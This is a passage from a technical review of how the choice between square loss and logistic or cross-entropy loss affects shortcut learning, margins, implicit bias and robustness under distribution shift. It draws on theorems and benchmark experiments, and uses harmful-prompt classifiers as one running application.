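The other three losses also beat cross-entropy on every dataset under both tuning methods. These gains on data where a shortcut fails are large, but equal margins may not fully explain them. In each dataset, more than 75% of the examples belong to one class, so Puli and colleagues let the target margin or the scale of the loss differ between classes and tuned these settings on validation data. Cross-entropy had no such settings, so some of the improvement could come from correcting the class imbalance, as with the VS-loss.

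### How far this supports square loss

Puli and colleagues did not include plain square loss among their four modifications, but it also encourages equal margins, so their theorem applies to it. In the linear example, the only weight vector with zero square loss is the one that uses the intended feature alone, so gradient descent must converge to it. Logistic loss gave a test accuracy below 40% on the same data, whereas a model fully trained with square loss would reach 100%. The choice of loss alone can therefore determine whether a classifier stays accurate under a shift.

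The argument fails when there are more features than examples. Puli and colleagues point out that many weight vectors then give equal margins. Square loss selects the shortest of these. In the example with 100 training vectors, every training margin is exactly 1, but the classifier still misclassifies the rare group. The networks in the benchmarks were also overparameterised, so the theorem does not explain why the modified losses did better there.

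It also matters that the intended feature always has the same size in Puli and colleagues' model. Suppose that it equals the label plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, that the shortcut equals the label in 90% of examples, and that there is unlimited training data. One can then calculate both solutions exactly:

| Error rate | Logistic loss | Square loss |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs from the training distribution | 7.0% | 8.9% |
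| Inputs where the shortcut points to the wrong class | 54% | 89% |

Square loss does far worse on the rare group because the shortcut has a constant size. A classifier that relies on the shortcut keeps 90% of its margins close together, while one that relies on the noisy feature has margins that are more spread out. Square loss favours equal margins, so it favours the feature whose strength varies less, which may not be the intended one. It failed in Example A for a similar reason, since the intended feature was three times as strong in one training vector as in the other.

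The theorem would apply to a probe that detects harmful prompts only if some combination of activations took one fixed value on all harmful prompts and the opposite value on all harmless ones. That seems unlikely when some prompts are blatantly harmful and others are borderline.

### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues (2021), who devised spectral decoupling, instead attribute shortcuts to the flattening of cross-entropy at large margins, an explanation that Puli and colleagues summarise and criticise. Once a shortcut has given most examples large margins, other features in those examples receive too little gradient for the network to learn them well, a problem Pezeshki and colleagues call gradient starvation. Spectral decoupling limits the size of the scores, which in their analysis lets the network learn each feature independently.

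The proof by Pezeshki and colleagues assumes that the network behaves like a linear model in fixed features and that different training examples are nearly perpendicular in those features. Puli and colleagues show that their linear example violates the second assumption, because many pairs of training inputs have inner products above 100. Spectral decoupling still stops the model from relying on the shortcut in that example, so it can't work only by countering gradient starvation, at least in the form that Pezeshki and colleagues analysed.

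*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows a similar mechanism in a two-layer network that does learn its own features. The network is trained with logistic loss on fresh random batches. Every input coordinate is +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, which no linear classifier can compute. The third coordinate is a shortcut that usually equals the label.

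The network provably learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate. The examples that agree with the shortcut then have large margins, which slows learning and suppresses the intended feature. At the end of the analysed training period, accuracy is close to 100% on examples that agree with the shortcut and close to 0% on the rest. Without the shortcut, about the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the intended rule. The proof requires the share of examples that contradict the shortcut to shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. Preliminary evidence suggests that when this share stays constant, the network eventually learns the intended rule but also keeps the shortcut.

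Neither account gives a clear reason to switch to square loss, which flattens at a smaller margin than logistic loss. Square loss also pushes margins above 1 back down to 1, which can reduce a shortcut's weight if the shortcut caused the excess. LaBonte and Muthukumar also cite earlier work that found that networks that behave almost linearly learn shortcuts early under square loss.

### Balancing the data and stopping early

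Removing examples often helps rare groups more than changing the loss. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples at random until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the data with weighted examples. Average error was about 11% for both.

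Discarding data works where weighting fails because it removes constraints, while weighting only repeats them. In the small example, keeping only ten of the 90 vectors that agree with the shortcut makes the two groups equal in size, and the weight on the shortcut falls to exactly zero under both losses. The classifier then gets every new prompt right, although it learns from only 20 examples.

Wang and colleagues' results for CelebA allow a direct comparison. These networks also fitted all their training data.

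| Training method | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with or without the usual weights | 43.1% |
| VS-loss | 51.3% |
| Polynomial tail with tuned weights | 53.3% |
| Cross-entropy with group DRO | 60.4% |
| Polynomial tail with group DRO | 66.5% |
| Cross-entropy on a balanced subset | 72.1% |

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. The new loss scored 10 points higher than cross-entropy, and balancing scored 29 points higher, though the balanced result has a standard error of 8.6 points. Balancing is not always better. On the CIFAR-10 task, its average accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 60.5% for cross-entropy on all the data.

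Early stopping had a similar effect to balancing, as the first step in the small example suggests. With the usual weights, early stopping raised cross-entropy's average accuracy on CelebA from 79.3% to 84.9%. The polynomial tail's advantage with larger weights shrank from 4 points to 0.8, which is within the noise. On CIFAR-10, the polynomial tail kept an advantage of about 1 to 2 points.

Optimiser settings can matter as much as the loss. In Puli and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights moved cross-entropy's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, about twice the gain from their best loss. They suggest that a high learning rate and a high penalty prevent the margins from growing very unequal. Their modified losses were much less sensitive to these settings, with worst-group accuracy above 70% at every combination they tried,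 whereas cross-entropy exceeded 60% at only two of eight. This helps developers who can't tune on examples labelled by group. In their linear example, the penalty did little, as the best accuracy was about 50% and stronger penalties lowered it.

More recent benchmarks also show large gains from balancing. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on CivilComments, and resampling the training data to correct imbalances raised it to 73.3%. That gain of almost 10 points is about the same as the gain from spectral decoupling in Puli and colleagues' experiments. Park and colleagues' own method, which penalises a classifier for relying on directions in which groups with the same label differ, reached 74.0%.

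All of these methods are harder to apply when the training data has no examples of a group, as with a new kind of attack on a content filter. Park and colleagues tested this case on coloured digits by removing one combination of label and colour. Worst-group accuracy was 9.7% with ordinary training, 16.3% with resampling, 44.1% with group DRO and 59.6% with their own method.

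## Theory for non-linear networks

The networks in the shortcut benchmarks change their features during training, so the theorems about linear classifiers don't cover them. For logistic loss, a weaker form of much of the linear theory still holds, because training still leads towards a solution of a margin problem, though not always the best one. For square loss, comparable results exist only in special cases.

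### Logistic loss and the margin of a network

Most of the theory concerns homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its score on every input by c^L. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU networks without intercepts are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. Doubling every weight of such a network with three layers therefore multiplies every score by 8 and changes no verdict. As with linear classifiers, only the direction of the parameter vector θ matters for classification. Researchers compare directions using the normalised margin, which is the smallest training margin divided by |θ|^L and so does not depend on the length of θ.

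Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analysed training from the moment the total logistic loss falls below log 2, or about 0.69. An example on the wrong side of the boundary costs at least that much by itself, so below this threshold the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, they proved, the weights grow without limit and a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Any direction in which the weights settle is a stationary point of this problem:

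minimise |θ|² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

This is the maximum-margin problem for linear classifiers with the network's score in place of w·x.

Lyu and Li did not prove that the direction converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which it circles forever. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) ruled this out for networks built from standard parts such as ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers. They proved that the path traced by the direction has finite length, so the direction converges, and so do the normalised margins. For ReLU networks, both papers assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

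### Why a stationary point can fall short

A stationary point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which here require θ to be a sum of non-negative multiples of the gradients of the training margins, with positive multiples only for examples whose margin is exactly 1. For a linear classifier, the problem is convex, so these conditions identify the maximum-margin solution. For a network, the problem is not convex, and a point can satisfy the conditions even when a nearby parameter vector is shorter and has the same margins.

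*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden neurons. The training inputs are (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both with label +1. Suppose the first neuron is initially active on both inputs (its weighted sum is positive) and the second is active on neither. Ordinary random initialisation produces this with a fixed positive probability. The second neuron then receives no gradient and never changes. The first is trained on both inputs, which point in nearly opposite directions, so it turns towards (0, 1), the only direction they share.

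Once the margins are rescaled to 1, the squared length of the parameter vector is 8. A squared length of about 3.9 would be enough if each neuron handled one input instead, so training reaches only about half of the largest possible normalised margin. This can change the scores of new inputs. The trained network's limit gives the input (1, −0.1) a score of zero, although it is only 20 degrees from the first training input. The network with the largest margin gives it 0.92.

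Choosing training inputs that are closer to opposite can make the shortfall in the margin arbitrarily large. However, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth do reach the largest margin. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the stationary point is at least a local optimum if every hidden neuron's weighted sum is non-zero on every training example. Even this guarantee fails for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at different positions.

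### Skip connections and intercepts

Homogeneity excludes intercepts, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks that are nearly homogeneous, meaning that the deviation from exact scaling grows more slowly than the score. The extension covers all three features, as well as ResNets, a common family of image networks, if they have no batch normalisation. It does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, so the standard transformers behind language models are still outside the theory. The proof is for exponential loss and requires the training loss to first fall below a stricter threshold than Lyu and Li's.

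The margin problem in this extension involves only the part of the network that dominates when the weights are very large. It excludes skip connections, because a skip connection multiplies fewer weights together than the layer it bypasses. Real training runs are unlikely to produce weights that large. In a network of order M, the length of the weight vector grows like (log t)^(1/M), where t is training time. A 50-layer ResNet has order 50, so if that rate held exactly, increasing the training time from a thousand units to a million would lengthen the weight vector by only about 1.4%.

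### Square loss and a single ReLU neuron

The proofs for logistic loss rely on the weights growing without bound. With square loss, the weights can usually converge to a finite perfect fit, of which there may be many. For linear models, a separate argument showed that gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm. That argument fails for ReLU networks because an input no longer affects a neuron's weights once the neuron is inactive on it.

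Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, show the consequences for a single ReLU neuron with three weights, trained from zero. Two of the inputs are (3, −1, 0) with label 16 and (4, 2, 0) with label 18. The third is (0, γ, γ) with label 0. The shortest perfect fit is always (5, −1, 0), but gradient flow finds it only when γ is zero:

| γ | Weights that gradient flow reaches |
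|---|---|
| 0 | (5, −1, 0) |
| 1 | (5, −1, about −0.04) |
| 2 | (5, −1, about −0.11) |
| 5 | (5, −1, about −0.21) |

Early in training, the two large labels push the second weight above zero. The neuron then gives a positive output on the third input, whose label is 0, so gradient flow lowers both the second and the third weight. Later the second weight falls towards −1 and the neuron becomes inactive on the third input, after which the third weight cannot return to zero.

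The same set of weight vectors fits the data perfectly in each of the last three rows, but training ends at a different one each time. If training always ended at the fit with the smallest value of some fixed quantity, such as length, this could happen only if the three fits were tied on that quantity. Vardi and Shamir prove more generally that if gradient flow always ended at the perfect fit that minimises some function of the weights, that function would have to be constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

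This result is only a limited setback. In the example, the third weight is off by about 0.2 in a vector of length 5.1, and Vardi and Shamir prove that the solution is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. If the activation function always increases, as leaky ReLU does, and gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, that fit is the one closest to the starting weights.

### High-dimensional data and attention

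That example has three hand-picked inputs. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead studies random high-dimensional inputs, for ReLU models with one or two neurons trained with square loss. Its theorems require a much higher dimension than the results for linear models on when the two losses agree. For labels of ±1, the effective dimension d₂ must be well above n² and d∞ well above n^1.5, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, these thresholds are a million and about 32,000, each multiplied by a large constant.

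Under these conditions, the set of examples that activate each neuron soon stops changing. The final weights then lie at a distance of order √(n/V) from the minimum-norm solution, where V is the total variance of the features. Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close but not identical. However, when the inputs are nearly perpendicular and the labels are ±1, the minimum-norm solution has a length of about the same order as that distance. Both the distance and the weights shrink as V grows, but classifications depend on the weights' relative sizes, so the theorem does not guarantee that the two solutions classify new inputs alike.

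Square loss can also lead to a margin problem. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) trained attention models on sequences of random vectors. The last vector in each sequence is correlated with one earlier vector at a hidden position, and the model has to output the vector that comes right after that earlier one. The attention mechanism scores the last vector against all the others, and the softmax function turns the scores into proportions. Softmax gives one position the whole share only when the gaps between its score and the others are infinite, so a nearly perfect fit needs very large model weights.

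In a simplified attention model trained with square loss, Gonon and colleagues observed that the weights kept growing and that their direction approached a maximum-margin separator between the matching position and the others. Their proof needs more assumptions than the corresponding results for logistic loss. It applies only to runs in which the loss tends to zero and regularity conditions specific to square loss hold. It also assumes a geometric property of the data, which holds with high probability and rules out perfect fits with finite weights. The example suggests that the difference between the losses depends partly on the architecture, since square loss behaves more like logistic loss when no finite weights can bring it to zero.

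### Fixed features and learned features

In one regime, the linear results apply directly. If the parameters stay close to their starting values θ₀, the score is approximately

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where φ(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters at the start. This is a linear model with one fixed feature per parameter. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and very wide networks with suitable starting weights can be in it. The matrix XXᵀ in the linear formulas becomes a kernel matrix K, whose entries are φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ). If the network starts with a score of zero on every input, the sign test for agreement between the two losses also carries over, with β = K⁻¹y.

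The loss can determine whether the features change at all. Training with square loss can reach a perfect fit within this regime and stop there, but logistic loss eventually forces a homogeneous network out of it, because the weights have to grow without limit. In an example from Ji and Telgarsky, the scores of a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden neurons kept changing after it had classified every training example correctly, and they did not end up close to those of the maximum-margin classifier on the starting features.

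Lyu and Li's results also imply that, if the network is smooth, its final parameters are the maximum-margin solution of a linear problem whose features are the gradients at the final direction. The linear theorem still holds at the end of training, but for features that training has produced, and a different loss may produce different features.

*Regression as Classification* (2022) studies how the choice between regression and classification affects the features of two-layer networks with one-dimensional inputs. It represents a network by the weight placed on each possible hidden neuron. For regression, it minimises the total weight needed to match every label exactly. Any network that exactly fits labels of 0 and 1 also satisfies the constraints of the paper's classification problem, which are looser.

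A small example shows how that freedom affects the features. The inputs −1 and −0.5 have label −1, and the inputs 0.5 and 1 have label +1. An exact fit must be level between the first two inputs, rise, and be level again between the last two. The score must therefore bend at least twice, and each bend requires a hidden neuron that switches on or off there. The straight line 2x gives every example a margin of at least 1 with no bends. A network trained with square loss has to learn where to bend, but one trained with logistic loss may not need to. The different features need not change any predicted label here, because the line and a symmetric exact fit both change sign at zero.

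### The scale of the starting weights

The size of the starting weights influences whether a network stays in the lazy regime. Vardi and Shamir credit Woodworth and colleagues with an exact result for square loss in diagonal linear networks, which multiply weights together but still compute a linear score. Large starting weights lead to the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean length, while small ones lead to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to use few features.

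**Example C** shows how this can affect a shortcut. The only training vector is z = (1, 2). Its first feature is the intended one, and its second is a shortcut twice as strong. Each weight in the score has the form u² − v², and gradient flow trains every u and v from the same starting value α. In the test vector, (3, −1), the shortcut points to the wrong class.

| Starting value α | Weights under square loss | Margin on the test vector |
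|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.20, right |
| 0.1 | (0.07, 0.47) | −0.27, wrong |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.50) | −0.48, wrong |

With small starting weights, the stronger feature grows much faster and eventually determines nearly all of the network's output. A network trained with square loss misclassifies the test vector whenever α is below about 0.25.

With only one training vector, logistic loss moves the weights along the same path as square loss but never stops, so the share of the intended feature falls towards zero for every α. The classifier starts to misclassify the test vector when the training margin passes 15.7α². For α = 1, the training loss is then about 0.00000016. A developer who stopped training before that point would see the test vector classified the same way under both losses, although in the limit only the square-loss classifier is right.

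### Adam and gradient descent

Developers usually train networks with Adam, while most of the theorems are about plain gradient descent. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on two-layer ReLU networks. In its synthetic data, one class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above and one below the horizontal axis. The best boundary bends, because the vertical position also carries information.

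In a proof that assumes unlimited data and a loss equal to −m, where m is the margin, gradient flow learns a straight boundary that uses only the horizontal position, while a simplified Adam without momentum learns a bent one that uses both the horizontal and vertical positions. Under some conditions on the clusters, a bent boundary of this kind has a lower error rate. Both logistic and square loss are close to a constant minus a multiple of m when margins are small, so the result is relevant to early training under either loss. The choice of optimiser can therefore matter before the two losses begin to differ.

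Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam gave better worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. This doesn't make Adam safer in general. In Example A, a classifier trained using only the signs of the gradient relied on a shortcut that the classifier trained with gradient descent ignored.

### Large steps and weight decay

Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the curvature of the training loss is at most about 2/η. As a function of the margin, square loss has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, while that of logistic loss falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. A large step size can therefore prevent gradient descent from settling at some perfect fits under square loss, but under logistic loss this restriction weakens as the margins grow.

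In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) proved this for networks with a single input feature. For any labels on n evenly spaced points, including random ones, they constructed a network that fits every label with margin γ and has a curvature of at most order (n²γ + 1)exp(−γ). For 100 points and a margin of 30, that expression is about 0.00000003. Earlier work showed that under square loss, perfect fits to noisy labels are always sharply curved, so gradient descent with large steps cannot settle on them. With noisy labels, square loss and a large step size may therefore prevent some of the memorisation that logistic loss permits. The theorem shows that flat solutions can fit noisy labels, but it does not show that gradient descent reaches those solutions. Cai and colleagues also allow any fixed step size, provided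 the network is smooth and the loss has already fallen to a level inversely proportional to the step size.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevents flat memorising solutions if it keeps the weights small enough. Qiao and Wang prove that networks with bounded weights cannot overfit badly in their setting, even under logistic loss.

With a very small penalty, the losses also differ in the way they do for linear classifiers. Lyu and Li cite a proof by Wei and colleagues that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the parameters that minimise the penalised logistic loss approach the true maximum-margin direction. For square loss, the corresponding limit is the shortest parameter vector that gives every example a margin of exactly 1. However, both limits describe the parameters that minimise the penalised loss, which gradient descent on a network may not find.

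### Stopping long before the limit

Lyu and Li measured how slowly the margin grows in practice. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST handwritten digits with a constant step size, and after 10,000 passes through the data the normalised margin was about 0.00018 and still rising. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Few developers train a classifier for nearly that long, so training typically ends well before the network reaches the direction that the theory describes.

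Getting closer to the limit of training is not always desirable. In the linear matrix classifier from the discussion of spectral descent, each example has its own pattern, which helps the classifier memorise that example's label. Braun and colleagues prove that if these patterns are exactly perpendicular, spectral descent converges to a direction that contains only the memorised patterns and none of the class signal. Tiny random correlations between the patterns are enough to restore the signal. The quality of a limit can therefore depend on details of the data that a developer would not think to check.

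### Data that the model never fits

All the margin theorems assume a perfect fit. Lyu and Li's condition requires a total loss below 0.69, which for a million predicted words means an average loss below 0.0000007 per word. Language-model pretraining does not achieve this, because many continuations of a text are unpredictable and developers usually show a model most of its pretraining text only a few times. Implicit bias, in the sense of which perfect fit training reaches, therefore explains little about pretraining.

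Logistic loss and square loss estimate different functions of the probability that a prompt is harmful. If a fraction p of the prompts with certain features are harmful, the score that minimises the expected logistic loss is log(p/(1 − p)), and the score that minimises the expected square loss is 2p − 1. For p = 0.9, these are 2.2 and 0.8. Both scores are positive exactly when p is above one half, so a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would classify prompts from the training distribution the same way under both losses.

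A less flexible model may represent one of these functions but not the other. This explains why logistic loss had the lower overall error in the earlier example with a noisy intended feature and a shortcut of constant size. There, log(p/(1 − p)) is a linear function of the two features and 2p − 1 is not, so only the logistic classifier could reach the lowest possible error. Even flexible networks can give different outputs on inputs outside the training distribution, because the training data do not determine the score there under either loss.

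### Whether gradient descent is needed at all

Some researchers think that the architecture, rather than gradient descent, explains why networks generalise. They point to experiments with Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. If most of the networks that fit also generalise, then almost any way of finding one will produce a network that generalises. Madhow and Wang's theorem about randomly drawn networks supports this position for data that a much smaller network can explain.

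*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reviews conflicting experiments on Guess and Check. Chiang and colleagues found that it generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein then identified confounding factors in that comparison. In their own experiments, gradient descent generalised better, especially in wide networks, and extra width did not help Guess and Check.

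Alexander and colleagues avoided such confounders by proving results for a simple model, matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices is used to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. For several activation functions, and for none, they proved that Guess and Check gets worse as the network becomes wider. In the limit, it does no better than drawing random weights without using the data. With no activation function and suitably normalised weights, it gets better as the network becomes deeper, and in the limit it recovers the matrix perfectly. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

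The likely reason is how width and depth affect products of random matrices. A wide product resembles a matrix with independent random entries, so matching some measurements gives no information about the rest. A deep product is close to rank one, which already favours simple answers. Some architectures, but not all, can therefore have the same effect as an implicit bias.

This model is also relevant to unfamiliar inputs, because Alexander and colleagues test only on measurements perpendicular to all the training measurements. The training data provide no direct information about these, so the answers depend entirely on the architecture and the training procedure. Madhow and Wang's theorem does not cover unfamiliar inputs, so a developer could accept it and still expect the optimiser to affect how a filter handles a new kind of attack.

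Even Guess and Check depends on the loss in one respect, because the two losses set different standards for what counts as a fit. A different set of networks meets each standard, so a network drawn at random from one set may classify shifted inputs differently from one drawn at random from the other.

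## Experiments on networks trained with different losses

Theory shows that the loss can change which network training finds, but not how often this happens in the networks people use. Hui and Belkin (2020) ran the first broad comparison in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, when nearly everyone trained classifiers with cross-entropy. They trained ten architectures on language, speech and image data with each loss, using five random seeds per combination.

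By the paper's count, square loss was at least as accurate as cross-entropy on 22 of 28 tasks, including five ties. It did best on language (12 of 14) and speech (7 of 8). Its largest advantage was for a small network that recognises paraphrases, which scored 73.2% with square loss and 69.4% with cross-entropy. It fell furthest behind with EfficientNet, an image network, which scored 74.6% with square loss and 77.0% with cross-entropy on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Judging by the reported standard deviations, only about ten of the differences exceed two standard errors, although most of those favour square loss.

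Hui and Belkin took their training settings from published work on cross-entropy and changed little except the learning rate, which may have put square loss at a disadvantage. On the other hand, square loss got two extra settings on most tasks with many classes. If f_c is the score of the correct class, the loss was proportional to

k(f_c − M)² + the sum of the squared scores of all other classes.

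The ImageNet experiments use k = 15, which gives the correct class more influence relative to the 999 others, and set the correct class's target score, M, to 30.

They also had to remove the softmax function from the network's output, because it seemed to slow training with square loss. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) gives a reason. With softmax, the learning speed for a class under square loss is the speed under cross-entropy times K/(K − 1) · p(1 − p), where K is the number of classes and p is the probability currently assigned to the correct one. At the start p is 1/K, so the factor is also 1/K. With 1,000 classes, learning begins a thousand times more slowly than under cross-entropy.

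This comparison supported using square loss to train networks, but it did not test distribution shift. The test data were standard benchmark sets, and training stopped after five epochs without improvement in validation accuracy, whether or not the network fitted its training data perfectly.

### Nine losses on ImageNet

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared nine losses on the image network ResNet-50, tuning each loss separately and training eight networks with each. The losses were plain cross-entropy, six modified versions of it, sigmoid cross-entropy (which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question), and square loss. Square loss reached 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet and plain cross-entropy 77.0%, which was not a significant difference. The other seven losses all beat plain cross-entropy, by up to 0.9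 percentage points.

A layer-by-layer comparison, using a similarity measure that ignores rotation and overall scale, found that networks trained with different losses had very similar activations through most of their depth. Consistent differences appeared only from about the 13th of 16 blocks onward. In the layer just before the output, 92.8% of activations were non-zero under plain cross-entropy, but fewer than 25% were under square loss.

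The losses also differed in how tightly each class clustered in that layer. Kornblith and colleagues measured class separation as 1 minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within a class to the average cosine distance overall. It is 0 when classes overlap completely and 1 when the representations of all images in a class point in the same direction.

They then reused the networks on eight other image datasets in two ways. In one, they froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on its last-layer features. In the other, they fine-tuned the network, continuing to train all its weights on the new data. The table shows results for four of the losses on a dataset of 196 car models.

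| Loss used on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen features | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Square loss | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Square loss gave the worst frozen features on all eight datasets, although the gap on the cars dataset was one of the two largest. After fine-tuning, the average accuracy over the eight datasets was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss. Fine-tuning changes the last layers most, and those are the layers where the networks trained with different losses had differed.

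Class separation seems to matter more than the choice of loss. In cosine softmax, a higher temperature separates the classes more. At the lowest temperature, Kornblith and colleagues got 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and 62.9% on cars using the network's frozen features. At the highest, they got 77.6% and 25.7%. A network that pulls all images of a class together discards the differences between them, and a new task may depend on those differences. When the new task used the ImageNet classes again, the ranking reversed, and plain cross-entropy gave the worst features.

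### Frozen and fine-tuned classifiers

A safety classifier built on frozen features can only use information that the original training kept. The loss used to train the underlying network can therefore matter a great deal, especially if the safety task depends on distinctions the original task did not need. However, the classifier's developer usually can't choose that loss. Kornblith and colleagues trained every new linear classifier with penalised logistic regression, so their results don't show which loss to use for the new classifier itself.

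The loss used in the earlier training appears to matter little for a filter made by fine-tuning a whole network. But that part of the experiment did not compare losses for the fine-tuning stage, and it measured accuracy only on ordinary test data.

*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) tests one way a training loss can make a network discard information. In its synthetic images, one factor determines which label is more likely, and a second factor changes only how likely that label is. A network trained with hinge loss can ignore the second factor without making more errors, but using that factor lowers the logistic loss. The paper then freezes the trained networks and trains a new output layer on each with logistic loss. The networks first trained with logistic loss give better probabilities, and the gap is clearer in measures of probability, such as the Brier score, than in accuracy.

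Tight clustering is a better explanation than this mechanism for why square loss transferred so badly on ImageNet. This mechanism probably doesn't explain it, because the score that minimises expected square loss also depends on the exact probability of each label, so square loss should preserve the second factor too.

### The same networks on shifted images

Kornblith and colleagues also tested their ImageNet networks, without further training, on five datasets that keep the ImageNet classes but change the images. This directly compares square loss with cross-entropy under distribution shift, with eight seeds and separate tuning.

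| Test set | Plain cross-entropy | Square loss | Range over all nine losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 65.0% | 65.3% | 65.0–65.9% |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 2.7% | 4.5% | 2.7–4.8% |
| Sketches | 21.8% | 22.4% | 21.8–24.8% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 36.8% | 36.3% | 36.3–39.2% |
| Corrupted images (ImageNet-C), error index, lower is better | 75.9 | 74.6 | 72.5–75.9 |

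Square loss did slightly better on four of the five and slightly worse on the renditions. The standard errors are about 0.1, so most of these differences are probably real, but they are small compared with the accuracy lost to the shift. Accuracy fell by about 55 points from ordinary images to sketches under both losses. Switching to square loss recovered 0.6 points, and switching to cosine softmax recovered about 3.

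These networks reached only 91.6% to 93.6% accuracy on their training data, partly because Kornblith and colleagues stopped each run at its best validation accuracy. The results are therefore good evidence about losses as developers use them, but they can't show which of many perfect fits training with each loss would produce.

### A test of which feature the network uses

A much smaller experiment, in *The Effect of the Loss on Generalization* (Baltatzis, Le Folgoc and colleagues, 2021), does examine perfect fits. The researchers drew artificial images of lung nodules, small growths that doctors look for in scans. They gave "malignant" nodules spiky outlines and "benign" ones smooth outlines. They could vary brightness separately from shape, which let them make brightness agree with the label in training and then reverse that relationship.

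The experiments compared cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which moves images of the same class closer together in the network's features and pushes images of different classes apart. After contrastive training, the network's features were frozen and a classifier was trained on top of them with cross-entropy. Every network classified all its training images correctly.

In the main test, malignant nodules had a brightness of 180 and benign ones 160. The average brightness of the whole image was the same for both classes, because the benign nodules were smooth and covered more of the background. The network could therefore use either the nodule's shape or its own brightness to classify the image.

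| Test images | Cross-entropy | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant nodules brighter, as in training | 96% | 100% |
| Benign nodules brighter | 94% | 27% |

The cross-entropy network had evidently learned to classify nodules by shape, and the contrastive network by brightness. Maps of which pixels influenced the output were consistent with this, as the cross-entropy network responded to the nodule's outline and the contrastive network to its centre.

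Cross-entropy did not always protect against the shortcut. When both kinds of nodule had a brightness of 150 in training, the malignant images were slightly darker on average (110, compared with 114 for benign images). Both networks used that difference. When the researchers made malignant nodules brighter at test time, accuracy fell to 62% with cross-entropy and 15% with the contrastive loss. In another run, they lowered the training brightness of benign nodules in the main test from 160 to 150, and the cross-entropy network's accuracy on the reversed images fell from 94% to 59%.

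The experiment shows that two networks with perfect training scores can rely on different features, but it is weak evidence that the loss was responsible. Baltatzis and colleagues report one result for each setting, with no repeated seeds, and they changed the training procedure as well as the loss. They also used only 170 training images and did not test square loss.

### Neural collapse

Some results on neural collapse suggest that the choice of loss should hardly matter when a large network trains for long enough. Neural collapse is a pattern in the last-layer features of the training data. The features of all examples in a class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far from one another and as far apart as possible. Two classes sit at opposite points, and three form an equilateral triangle. The output weights line up with these points, and the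 network assigns each input to the class whose point is nearest.

In *Are All Losses Created Equal*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) proved that this pattern is the only optimum for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy and two common variants, label smoothing and focal loss. Earlier work had covered square loss. The proof assumes classes of equal size and a penalty on large weights and features. It also treats the last-layer features as free variables, as if the network could give each training example any features at all.

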